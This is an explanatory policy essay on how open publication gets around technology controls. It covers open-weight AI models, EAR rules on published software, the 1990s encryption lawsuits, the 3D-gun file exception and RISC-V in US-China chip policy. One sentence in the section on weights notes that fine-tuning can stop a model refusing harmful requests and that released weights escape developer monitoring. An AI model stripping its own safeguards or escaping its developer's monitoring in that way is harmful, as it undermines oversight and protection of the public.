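# Open-weight AI models as a way around technology controls, and what this means for safety standards

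## What does it mean to get around a technology control by being open?

Technology controls are rules that governments use to decide who may obtain, sell or use technology with military or other dangerous uses. Some stop goods at a border, some forbid dealings with particular companies, and some require manufacturers to test their products and take responsibility for them. Nearly all of them depend on someone, such as an exporter, manufacturer or service provider, whom officials can license, inspect or fine. Openly published technology often has nobody in that position. Once a designer posts a program or specification online for anyone to copy, officials have no shipment to stop, and later users can get it without asking anyone's permission.

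This difficulty arose with encryption software in the 1990s, then with RISC-V, a free specification for designing processors, and with the Android operating system. It now arises with AI models that anyone can download. In 2024, when the Biden administration was considering export controls on AI models, the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, cited the old restrictions on encryption as a warning. Matthew Eitel, who reported this for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), asked how the United States could control the spread of files when it could not keep Western chips out of Russian missiles.

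### What an export control does

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to give them to a foreign person. In the United States, the Treasury runs economic sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" items, which are commercial products that also have military uses (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Commerce rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

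BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* has exporters first check whether the EAR cover their item, and then classify it. Each item on the Commerce Control List has an export control classification number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Items that the EAR cover but that are not on the list are classified as EAR99. The exporter then looks up the destination in a chart of countries and reasons for control. An X in the relevant cell means that the exporter needs a licence, unless a licence exception applies. Finally, the exporter checks who will receive the item and what they will use it for, because an item that could go to most buyers in a country without a licence may still need one if BIS restricts the buyer or the use.

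The Entity List restricts exports based on who receives them. It names foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. BIS adds a party when it reasonably believes that the party is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Anyone sending a listed party the items specified in its entry needs a licence, even for items that a neighbouring firm could buy without one, and almost no licence exceptions are available. The list applies only to items that the EAR cover, and does not by itself stop a listed firm from selling its own products.

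Export controls are imperfect even for physical goods. Chip controls assume that officials can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Such leakage is normal in export control and is a different problem from the one openness creates.

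### How a safety standard differs

A safety standard requires whoever develops or deploys a product to take certain steps, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, monitoring how people use it, or reporting accidents. These duties mostly do not depend on who the customers are or which country they live in. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), signatories commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office.

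Openness can defeat such a duty without anything crossing a border. Concordia AI and Z.AI examined which protocols in an existing framework for managing the risks of advanced AI would still work once a developer had published its model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concluded that many would not, because they assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. For example, a company that runs a model on its own servers can label every image or text with its origin, but somebody who runs a downloaded copy can leave the label off. Z.AI is a Chinese company that publishes models itself, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

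### Weights, and the ways a model can be open

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, adjusting them step by step until it performs well on a huge body of examples. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators use it as a rough proxy for how capable the model is likely to be. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the EU presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" unless its developer can rebut the presumption, and treats 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose. In September 2024, BIS proposed that American developers report models above 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300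 years, to reach the European threshold of 10^25. Ten thousand such chips running without a pause would need about twelve days. Training at this level therefore takes a large stock of advanced chips, which is why the United States controls chips.

Using a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it, but the largest models still need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). At one byte per weight, the file would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the very largest open models to be concentrated among actors with money and expertise. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can run compressed versions of smaller models on ordinary consumer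 machines. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It can teach a model a language or a trade, and it can also stop it from refusing harmful requests.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people send the model requests through a service. The developer can refuse customers, log what they do and shut the service down. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. A developer cannot disable weights that the public has already downloaded.

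An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. People often call such models "open source", a term that in software implies that others can inspect, change and rebuild the whole product. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this overstates how open many AI models are, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers (2026) tried to clarify the terms. They reserve "Open Source AI" for releases that include the training code and either the training data or a detailed description of it. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them, under a licence without restrictions. "Weights Available AI" covers releases whose licence forbids certain uses, users or places.

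The last distinction matters legally, but it matters much less to anyone trying to keep a capability away from a determined adversary, since a person who ignores the licence ends up with the same file. Most writing on policy uses "open-weight" for both. In both cases, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards.

### Four routes around a control

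Openness can defeat a control in four ways, and one release may involve several of them.

The first is *exemption*, where the law does not cover published material. An American company may need a licence to send a controlled program to a customer in China. If it posts the same program on a public website open to everyone, the program is, with a few exceptions, no longer subject to the EAR, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An engineer at a firm on the Entity List can then download it like anyone else.

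In *substitution*, an open alternative replaces the controlled product. For example, a Chinese chip designer who cannot count on a licence for a foreign company's instruction set architecture (the specification of the commands that a processor can execute) can build on RISC-V, which needs no such licence. The law still covers the foreign design as fully as before, but the government that controls it has less leverage.

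*Transfer* occurs when a barred actor downloads a model it could not have made. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the models' licence terms explicitly forbade. Chip controls are meant to keep certain actors from carrying out very large training runs, but a download gives them the result of such a run without the chips. (Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can achieve something similar with closed models.) Exemption and transfer often occur in the same event, but exemption explains why nobody needed a licence, while transfer describes what the recipient gained.

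Openness can also help a restricted party with *distribution*. A seller that is barred from a market, or lacks the means to serve it, can reach buyers by publishing its product. DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American restrictions on chips, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips will struggle to run a worldwide service, and foreign governments can block a service in any case. Customers who download the weights supply the hardware themselves.

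The routes need different remedies. Congress or BIS could narrow the exemption for American models by rewriting a rule, but that would not affect a processor built on RISC-V or weights that a Chinese company publishes from China.

### Lawful use and evasion

Getting around a control by being open usually involves no wrongdoing, though the phrase suggests it. A developer who publishes a model and a foreign firm that downloads it are acting within the rules as written. Evasion, by contrast, is an offence. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* forbids any transaction or other action taken "with intent to evade" the regulations. For wilful violations, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and, on an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

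Gomes recounts that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The EAR covered these chips, and the smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. By contrast, a listed firm can download a published model without lying to anyone or receiving a controlled item.

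Breaching a private licence falls between these. If Meta's terms prohibit military use and a military laboratory uses the model anyway, the laboratory has broken Meta's conditions, and enforcing them is up to Meta, which has little chance of succeeding against a foreign army. BIS also forbids US persons to support weapons proliferation even when the technology is public, so an American engineer who helped a foreign missile programme could not use the software's free availability as a defence.

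If a developer published a program mainly so that one barred customer could have it, it is unclear how two rules would fit together. The ban on evasion covers any kind of action intended to evade the controls, while the rule on published software depends on whether the public can obtain the file and pass it on. A prosecutor would also have to prove the developer's intent.

### Two senses of "unenforceable"

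People who call a rule unenforceable because of open models may mean either of two things. One is that those it binds can break it at will, because no authority can see the breach or stop it. Restrictions on how people use downloaded weights come close to this. Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are released, the developer can no longer see who is using the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source.

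The other is that some obey the rule while others make it pointless without breaking it. Özcan and colleagues describe how, in 2025, one company could judge a model too dangerous to release with open weights while another published its equivalent with minimal evaluation. The first company's restraint would then protect very little. The same holds between countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse them.

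Secret breaches of a rule and open publication by someone outside the rule's reach need different remedies. A government can respond to secret breaches by looking for better ways to detect them, or by moving the duty to someone it can see, such as the company that hosts the files or rents out the chips. Heavier penalties on those who already comply do nothing about a publisher the rule doesn't reach. Dealing with such a publisher takes agreement among the countries and companies able to publish, or some way of living with the published model.

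Gomes goes further and argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can make matters worse, because users move to channels that nobody audits. Part of the evidence is a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is weak support for a claim about states, because it concerns staff ignoring an employer's policy, often with services that the provider can monitor. Chip smuggling is more relevant, though it also costs money, takes time and sometimes ends in arrest.

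A control can be partly avoided in both senses. A rule that some people break can still deter most people. If the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, a rule that binds only closed developers still delays the spread of a dangerous ability by that lag. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders manage to do in that time.

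## Why does export law leave published technology alone?

The exemption that lets a listed firm download a published program is in one short regulation, § 734.7 of the EAR. People usually justify the rule by pointing to the 1990s, when the US government tried to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad and eventually relented. Their conclusion that governments cannot control anything that anyone can copy is stronger than the encryption dispute supports, and the regulation now has an exception for files used to make guns.

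### What counts as published

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines unclassified technology or software as "published" once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes material available through a subscription anyone can buy, in a public library, through unlimited distribution at an open conference or on a public website. The rule also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers, as long as the researcher intends it to become public if it is accepted.

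Technology can count as published even if people have to pay for it, but not if it is kept secret. A company that shares a file with a hundred customers under a confidentiality agreement has not published it. The answer is less obvious when a licence lets anyone copy an AI model but forbids military use. Such a licence limits how people use the model but leaves them free to pass it on, so under the rule's wording the model would seem to be published. A licence that barred certain people or countries from receiving copies might have a different result.

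Published material is outside the EAR, so nobody has to check where it is going or who will receive it. An item that is subject to the EAR may need no licence for a particular sale, as BIS explains in its rules on scope, but the seller must still make these checks.

A companion rule, § 734.8, exempts some research results from export controls before they are published. It applies to fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Without the exemption, a university might therefore need a licence before a foreign doctoral student could see a colleague's unpublished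 results.

A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without bringing the research under the EAR. If the researchers or their employer decide to keep the results proprietary, the EAR apply again. A company can therefore remove its model weights from the EAR by choosing to post them on a public website. Until then, the weights are subject to the EAR, whether or not any category on the control list requires a licence for them.

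### Why the government might want such a rule

The drafters of the two rules gave no reasons in the text. Judges and commentators have mainly pointed to free speech, the needs of science and the futility of controlling published information. Under the First Amendment, American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are laws that require official permission before publishing. Scientists add that they find errors by showing their work to strangers, many of them foreign, so a licensing system would certainly slow American research but might not slow foreign adversaries.

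The argument that matters most for AI policy is that controls on published technology would be futile. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs officials considering controls on an emerging technology to weigh its development abroad, the effect of a control on American development, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread. Applying this test, Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check every user's identity, while determined actors could still obtain the files by theft or through intermediaries.

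These justifications cover different cases. The free speech argument applies to a publication whether or not a control would have worked, but it is weaker for a file that a machine executes and nobody reads. The futility argument is strong when the material is already abroad or many people outside the country could produce it, and much weaker before the release of something that only a few American companies can make. The early 2025 category for model weights, ECCN 4E091, covered only closed models, so it gave no evidence about whether a control on open ones would fail. People who predict that it would fail usually cite evidence from encryption.

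### PGP and the book that could travel

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department listed encryption software that could keep messages secret as a munition, alongside tanks and body armour. Its officials explained that foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide communications that the United States wanted to intercept.

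In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people posted it on the Internet, and copies soon reached users abroad. Federal investigators then examined whether this was an unlicensed export of a munition, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann. The investigation could not retrieve any copies, but it showed other programmers that they too might be investigated for publishing encryption software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later noted Zimmermann's case in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), along with two others. In one, the State Department had found a man in violation for posting an encryption program. In the other, a man had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

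In February 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, tested how far the controls went by asking the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier whose fifth part prints the source code of several encryption methods. Source code is a program as a human writes it, before a compiler translates it into the object code that a computer runs. The department answered within three weeks that it did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same source code, and the department classified it as a "defense article".

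Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him on every point. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the munitions list, so Judge Charles Richey considered only the constitutional claims. Richey assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating the diskette because of what it enabled people to do, not because of the ideas on it. He therefore applied a lenient test that the Supreme Court had developed in a case about burning draft cards. The test upholds a restriction that lies within the government's powers, serves an important interest and limits speech no more than that interest requires.

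Karn argued mainly that the restriction was futile. His *Amended Complaint* alleges that compiled versions of several of the book's algorithms were already on public servers outside the United States. Judge Richey refused to weigh this, holding that the harm from spreading encryption was a foreign policy judgment for the President. He added that lifting the restriction would in any case give foreign intelligence targets more encryption products to choose from. He found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently because Karn himself had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

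Allowing the export of code on paper but not on disk looks absurd if the purpose is to keep the code secret, since anyone with the book could type it in. It is more reasonable if the purpose is to make encryption less convenient, which is how government lawyers later defended it. They accepted that people could eventually use printed code, but argued that unlimited export of a ready-made product was a far greater threat.

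### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Snuffle could turn such a function into an encryption system with fewer than four printed pages of source code. The State Department told Bernstein that he would need a licence to publish the code, an academic paper about it or a set of plain English instructions. It dropped its claim over the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

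A district court held in 1996 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. That December, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose regulations already excluded published software. The new rules did not extend that exclusion to encryption. Posting encryption code on the Internet counted as exporting it unless the poster took steps to keep foreigners out, but the rules did not restrict the same code on paper. The district court struck these rules down too, in 1997, but its order was on hold during the appeal.

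On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one. The government had argued that it could license source code because code controls a machine directly. Judge Betty Fletcher replied for the majority that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. The majority also found that the licensing scheme lacked the safeguards a prior restraint needs. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had to decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the President had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The majority expressed no opinion on object code.

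In June the government asked for a rehearing of the decision. One reason the stakes were high, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), was that the panel had also held that courts could not separate the controls on other encryption products from the unlawful controls on source code, so commercial software might be freed from control as well. On 30 September the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel, as recorded in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). Case files kept by the EFF, a digital rights group, show that the court scheduled the new argument for 21 March 2000. People still cite the May opinion as establishing that code is speech, but a withdrawn opinion does not bind any court.

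The appeals ruling that still stands came from a case in Ohio, where Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook, but that an electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, even though code also makes a computer do something. The court said national security can outweigh the interest in speech, but the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. The court did not strike down the controls. Because the Commerce Department had since changed them, it sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new rules.

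### From a licence to an email, and then to nothing

The change had taken effect on 14 January 2000. In *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, allowed American companies to sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers in almost every country. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Embargoes on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained, and many products still needed a technical review before their first export.

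The rules were looser for public source code. A programmer who published it without charging royalties needed no review and only had to send the Bureau a copy or the web address, which they could email, by the time of export. If someone in an embargoed country then downloaded the code, the programmer would not count as having knowingly made a prohibited export.

This was a notification requirement, and the code stayed within the EAR under a licence exception. Later revisions took public encryption code outside the EAR once the notice had been sent. On 29 March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) removed most of the remaining paperwork, in a rule that implemented decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. According to the law firm Barnes Richardson's *BIS Eases Encryption Reporting and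 Self-Classification Requirements* (2021), the rule ended the email requirement for public source code unless the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published.

Paragraph (b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 742.15 Encryption items* sets out the current notification duty. Someone who posts source code that uses standard cryptography does not have to notify the government. Someone who posts non-standard cryptography must email BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator with the web address or a copy of the code. Moving the code to a new address requires another email, but updating it at the same address does not. The code can count as public even if its author charges a fee for commercial products made with it. A compiled program is also outside the EAR if it is publicly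 available and its source code meets these conditions. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, gives developers essentially the same test. However, guidance that BIS still had online in June 2026 describes the email as a condition for public source code generally.

Unpublished encryption software remains on the control list, and sending it anywhere except Canada requires a licence or a licence exception. The reason given in the regulation is the software's capacity to encrypt, not the ideas it conveys. The government made the same argument in court against Karn and Bernstein.

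### What the controls delayed, and what ended them

The controls did not keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. By the early 1990s anyone abroad who was willing to install PGP could have it. The controls had more effect on ordinary commercial products, because the companies selling them had reputations to protect and export departments. Many exported products had been held to 40-bit or 56-bit keys, and a January 2000 rule let companies upgrade mass-market products with those keys to 64 bits without a fresh review. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to find by trial than a 40-bit key.

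They also discouraged people from speaking. Junger kept his programs off his website while he litigated. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit quoted a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had reason to hide their dissatisfaction with the rules, because the same officials decided their licence applications.

No one outside the government knows how much foreign intelligence the United States gained in return. The evidence would be secret, and in *Karn* the judge declined to examine the question. The delay also harmed ordinary customers abroad, who received weaker protection against criminals as well as against American intelligence agencies. The dispute therefore cannot show whether the controls were worth having, but it does show that a government can slow the spread of software through companies and still fail to stop a free program already in circulation.

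The government's reasons for giving way are also less clear than the usual lesson implies. Karn argued in court that foreigners already had the software, but he lost. The timing suggests that litigation mattered, since the White House announced its new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after the *Bernstein* ruling and while the request for a rehearing was pending. The new rule's treatment of source code also closely addressed Bernstein's and Junger's complaints, and the rule came two months before the government would have had to defend the old one again.

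However, the rule went far beyond anything these plaintiffs had asked for. The Bureau of Export Administration justified it by citing privacy, electronic commerce and new opportunities for American companies to sell abroad, and did not mention the litigation. Several companies had warned the Bureau that the European Union might soon let its own firms export encryption freely, and the Bureau promised that American exporters would not be disadvantaged. It kept that promise in October 2000, when it eased exports to the EU and eight other countries. According to the Bureau, most of those who commented on the January rule were companies and trade associations, among them IBM, Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems.

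Openness probably contributed to the relaxation of the controls indirectly. The Bureau wrote that it had changed the treatment of source code partly to account for open-source development, and free software abroad strengthened the companies' complaint that the controls cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to get it. Commercial pressure seems to be the best explanation for the relaxation as a whole, while the court cases seem to explain much of the special treatment of source code. If so, a government willing to bear the commercial cost and rewrite the licensing procedure to satisfy judges could have kept the controls for longer.

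Encryption is also an imperfect precedent for AI models. A graduate student wrote Snuffle, and competent mathematicians in many countries could have written something similar. Few organisations can train the largest models, so regulators controlling them before release would have far fewer people to watch. People could take the code in *Applied Cryptography* abroad in a book, but they couldn't do that with a large model. Printed as pairs of characters, with 3,000 characters to a page, Kimi K3's weights would fill nearly two billion pages. Once a developer has posted the weights, though, they are as easy to copy as PGP was, apart from the size of the download.

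### The exception for gun files

The published exclusion has always had exceptions. Paragraph (b) of § 734.7 keeps published encryption software under the EAR unless it meets the conditions described above. Paragraph (c), which dates from January 2020, does the same for certain files used to make firearms. It covers software or technology posted online in an electronic format ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool, 3D printer or similar equipment that can use it to make a complete firearm or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism).

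The paragraph was written in 2020 as part of a wider transfer of many non-military firearms from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce. A court order of 6 March 2020 kept certain gun technology and software out of the transfer. Another court later set that order aside, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced that Commerce now had jurisdiction over the technology and software. Some of these files therefore came under Commerce control only in 2021.

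The exception covers only the ready-made file for a gun part, not a printed drawing of the part or a written explanation of how to machine it. The file saves the user the skill and labour of turning instructions into an object. The State Department drew a similar distinction between Karn's book and Karn's diskette, and that distinction has survived in export law long after the government stopped caring much about encryption source code.

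Paragraph (c) shows that BIS can exclude a kind of file from the general rule when it considers the file dangerous enough. It does not show that such a control works. Officials can use it to act against an American who posts a gun file without a required licence, but they cannot use it to recover copies, and it does not cover a file that a foreigner designs and posts abroad. Model weights resemble gun files in the respect that the drafters chose, since a machine runs them directly and people learn little by reading them. BIS could add a paragraph (d) for weights to § 734.7, though whether weights are speech is a separate constitutional question.

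## Did RISC-V and open-source Android let Chinese firms get around US controls?

RISC-V and open-source Android helped Chinese firms get around US controls, but less than American lawmakers feared, because a competitive chip or phone also depends on many things that nobody publishes. US restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards published technology. RISC-V gave their chip designers an alternative to British and American instruction sets, and Android's public source code let Huawei keep selling phones after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019.

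### What RISC-V frees a designer from

An instruction set architecture lists the commands a processor can execute, such as adding two numbers, and specifies how software must encode them. A program compiled for one instruction set will not run directly on a processor built for another, so a new set starts with almost no software. Most designers of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in phones, laptops and servers, therefore license an existing set. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AMD licenses one from Intel, and Apple licenses one from the British company Arm. Designers of specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia, usually write their own.

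RISC-V is an instruction set that originated at the University of California, Berkeley, and anyone may build processors that use it without paying or asking permission. Its base version has 47 instructions, while Intel's x86 and Arm's instruction set each have more than 1,000, according to *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. Designers add extensions as they need them.

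Small firms like RISC-V because it saves them licence fees, but Chinese firms care more that no supplier can withdraw it. Arm briefly suspended business with Huawei in 2019, then concluded that it could keep supplying its two latest architectures because they were of British origin. In December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful server cores, the Neoverse V series, to the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, because Arm expected the American and British governments to refuse export licences.

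RISC-V could not directly replace the finished Neoverse V-series core designs that Arm withheld from Alibaba, because it is a specification that leaves the design work to whoever adopts it.

### The layers of a chip

A core is the circuitry that carries out the instructions, and two companies can build very different cores for the same instruction set. ITIF gives the example of Intel's Pentium and AMD's Athlon, which had nearly identical instruction sets but radically different internal designs. Engineers use specialised design software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to turn a core into a layout, and a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chip from it. The finished processor also needs memory chips to hold the data it works on.

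A government can apply controls at any of these layers. RISC-V opens the first, and some engineers have opened part of the second. XiangShan, a project led by the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, publishes complete RISC-V core designs that other companies can use in their chips, but nobody has published a substitute for an advanced foundry.

### The argument over the standard

The RISC-V Foundation, which maintained the specification, moved from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020 and became RISC-V International. CSET attributes the move partly to a wish to insulate the organisation from geopolitics. ITIF adds that the foundation feared breaching American sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members. The move made little difference to the finished specification, which was already outside the EAR because it was published. But the move put the organisation's decisions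 about membership and publication beyond American control. CSET argues that BIS's only clear option afterwards was to restrict contributions from American companies and engineers.

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development* points out that these rules did not cover architectures. The worry about RISC-V concerned controls that might come later. CSET explains that BIS does not intend to loosen its performance threshold, so ordinary CPUs may one day cross it. China could then use the RISC-V instruction set to build its own CPUs.

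In 2023 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, called for requiring American companies to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. In a bipartisan letter to the Commerce Secretary on 1 November, the House Select Committee on China (2023) cited a report that China had accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022, and noted that Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer on the Entity List, was reportedly working with RISC-V. The signatories argued that the Export Control Reform Act already allowed Commerce to require such licences.

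Companies that used RISC-V objected at once. Jack Kang of SiFive, a Californian company that sells RISC-V designs, told Reuters that the restrictions would be "like banning us from working on the internet". SiFive had an obvious commercial interest, but ITIF made a more detailed case. It argued that companies keep their valuable designs out of the discussions because they give away whatever they contribute to a free standard. RISC-V International added that its specifications contained no more information than Arm and Intel already published about their own. The lawmakers also worried that engineers could pass on know-how in conversation, even if none of it was written into a standard. ITIF replied that the meetings deal with what instructions should do, and that each firm works out in private how to build them.

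The other main objection was that American firms would lose influence over the standard. CSET and ITIF both expected RISC-V to continue without them. ITIF thought the standard would probably split, leaving American firms to design for a version used only in the United States while Chinese firms shaped the one used everywhere else. Programmers would write first for the larger market. TechCentral reported that Calista Redmond, then head of RISC-V International, also warned that a split would produce incompatible products. CSET expected start-ups to move abroad or incorporate there from the start.

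US export controls had already disrupted standards work on 5G mobile networks to some extent. When Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American engineers could not be sure whether discussing a technical proposal in front of Huawei's staff counted as an unlicensed export. Some firms held back from standards meetings that Huawei still attended. In June 2020 BIS responded with a rule that let them share less sensitive technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended the permission to everyone on the Entity List and to some software, if the participants intended to publish the resulting standard. CSET argues that a licence requirement for RISC-V would have undermined this policy.

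The Commerce Department told the lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks of China's use of RISC-V, but would have to avoid harming American companies in the groups that develop the technology, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *US reviews risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology*. The department does not seem to have published the results.

In September 2025 Senator Mark Warner tried again, writing to BIS that Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on the RISC-V board and that two of them, Huawei and the processor designer Phytium, were on the Entity List (Warner, 2025). He asked BIS to consider using its power over "deemed exports", meaning controlled technology shown to foreign nationals, against American contributions to projects that listed firms help to govern. He did not want to end the exemption for open source in general, and his office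 said the target was bodies that were open in name only and worked more like cartels (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025). That test depends on who runs a project, but a published specification is available to everyone, whoever sits on the board. BIS would also have to reconcile Warner's proposal with its own permission for standards work.

As of early December 2026, the US does not seem to have adopted any rule aimed at RISC-V itself. Even proposals to tighten chip controls have tended to exclude ordinary processors. For example, Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that Congress require licences for advanced AI chips going to China, but expressly left out CPUs.

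### How far Chinese designers have come

The Chinese government has made RISC-V a national priority. In March 2025, Pan and Goh's *China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide, sources say* reported that eight government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage its use. On 10 April 2026, a vice-minister of industry listed faster RISC-V deployment among the priorities for the 2026–30 planning period, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities* (2026).

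The Chinese market for RISC-V main control chips grew from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion yuan (roughly $5.5 billion) in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm Frost & Sullivan reported in China Daily's *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (2026). Alibaba has shipped more than six billion chips based on its XuanTie RISC-V designs, according to 冀 (2026), *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局*, a Chinese press report on the same summit in October. The report also quotes Ni Guangnan, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, as saying that one in four of the world's processors now uses RISC-V.

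Ni's figure counts a washing machine's controller and a server processor as one chip each. RISC-V first spread in appliances, sensors and industrial equipment, where American controls hardly applied, so these numbers are better evidence of its popularity than of firms getting around those controls.

Servers are a better test, since Arm turned Alibaba away in that market. Engineers often compare processor cores by dividing their score on SPEC, a standard set of test programs, by their clock speed in gigahertz. Huxiu's *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts the entry level for high-performance computing at 15 points per gigahertz. By June 2026 the leading Chinese open-source core had reached 14.78. At least five commercial designs had passed 15, and a few had reached 16 to 18, with clock speeds above 3.4 gigahertz. More than ten companies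 in mainland China were working on RISC-V server chips.

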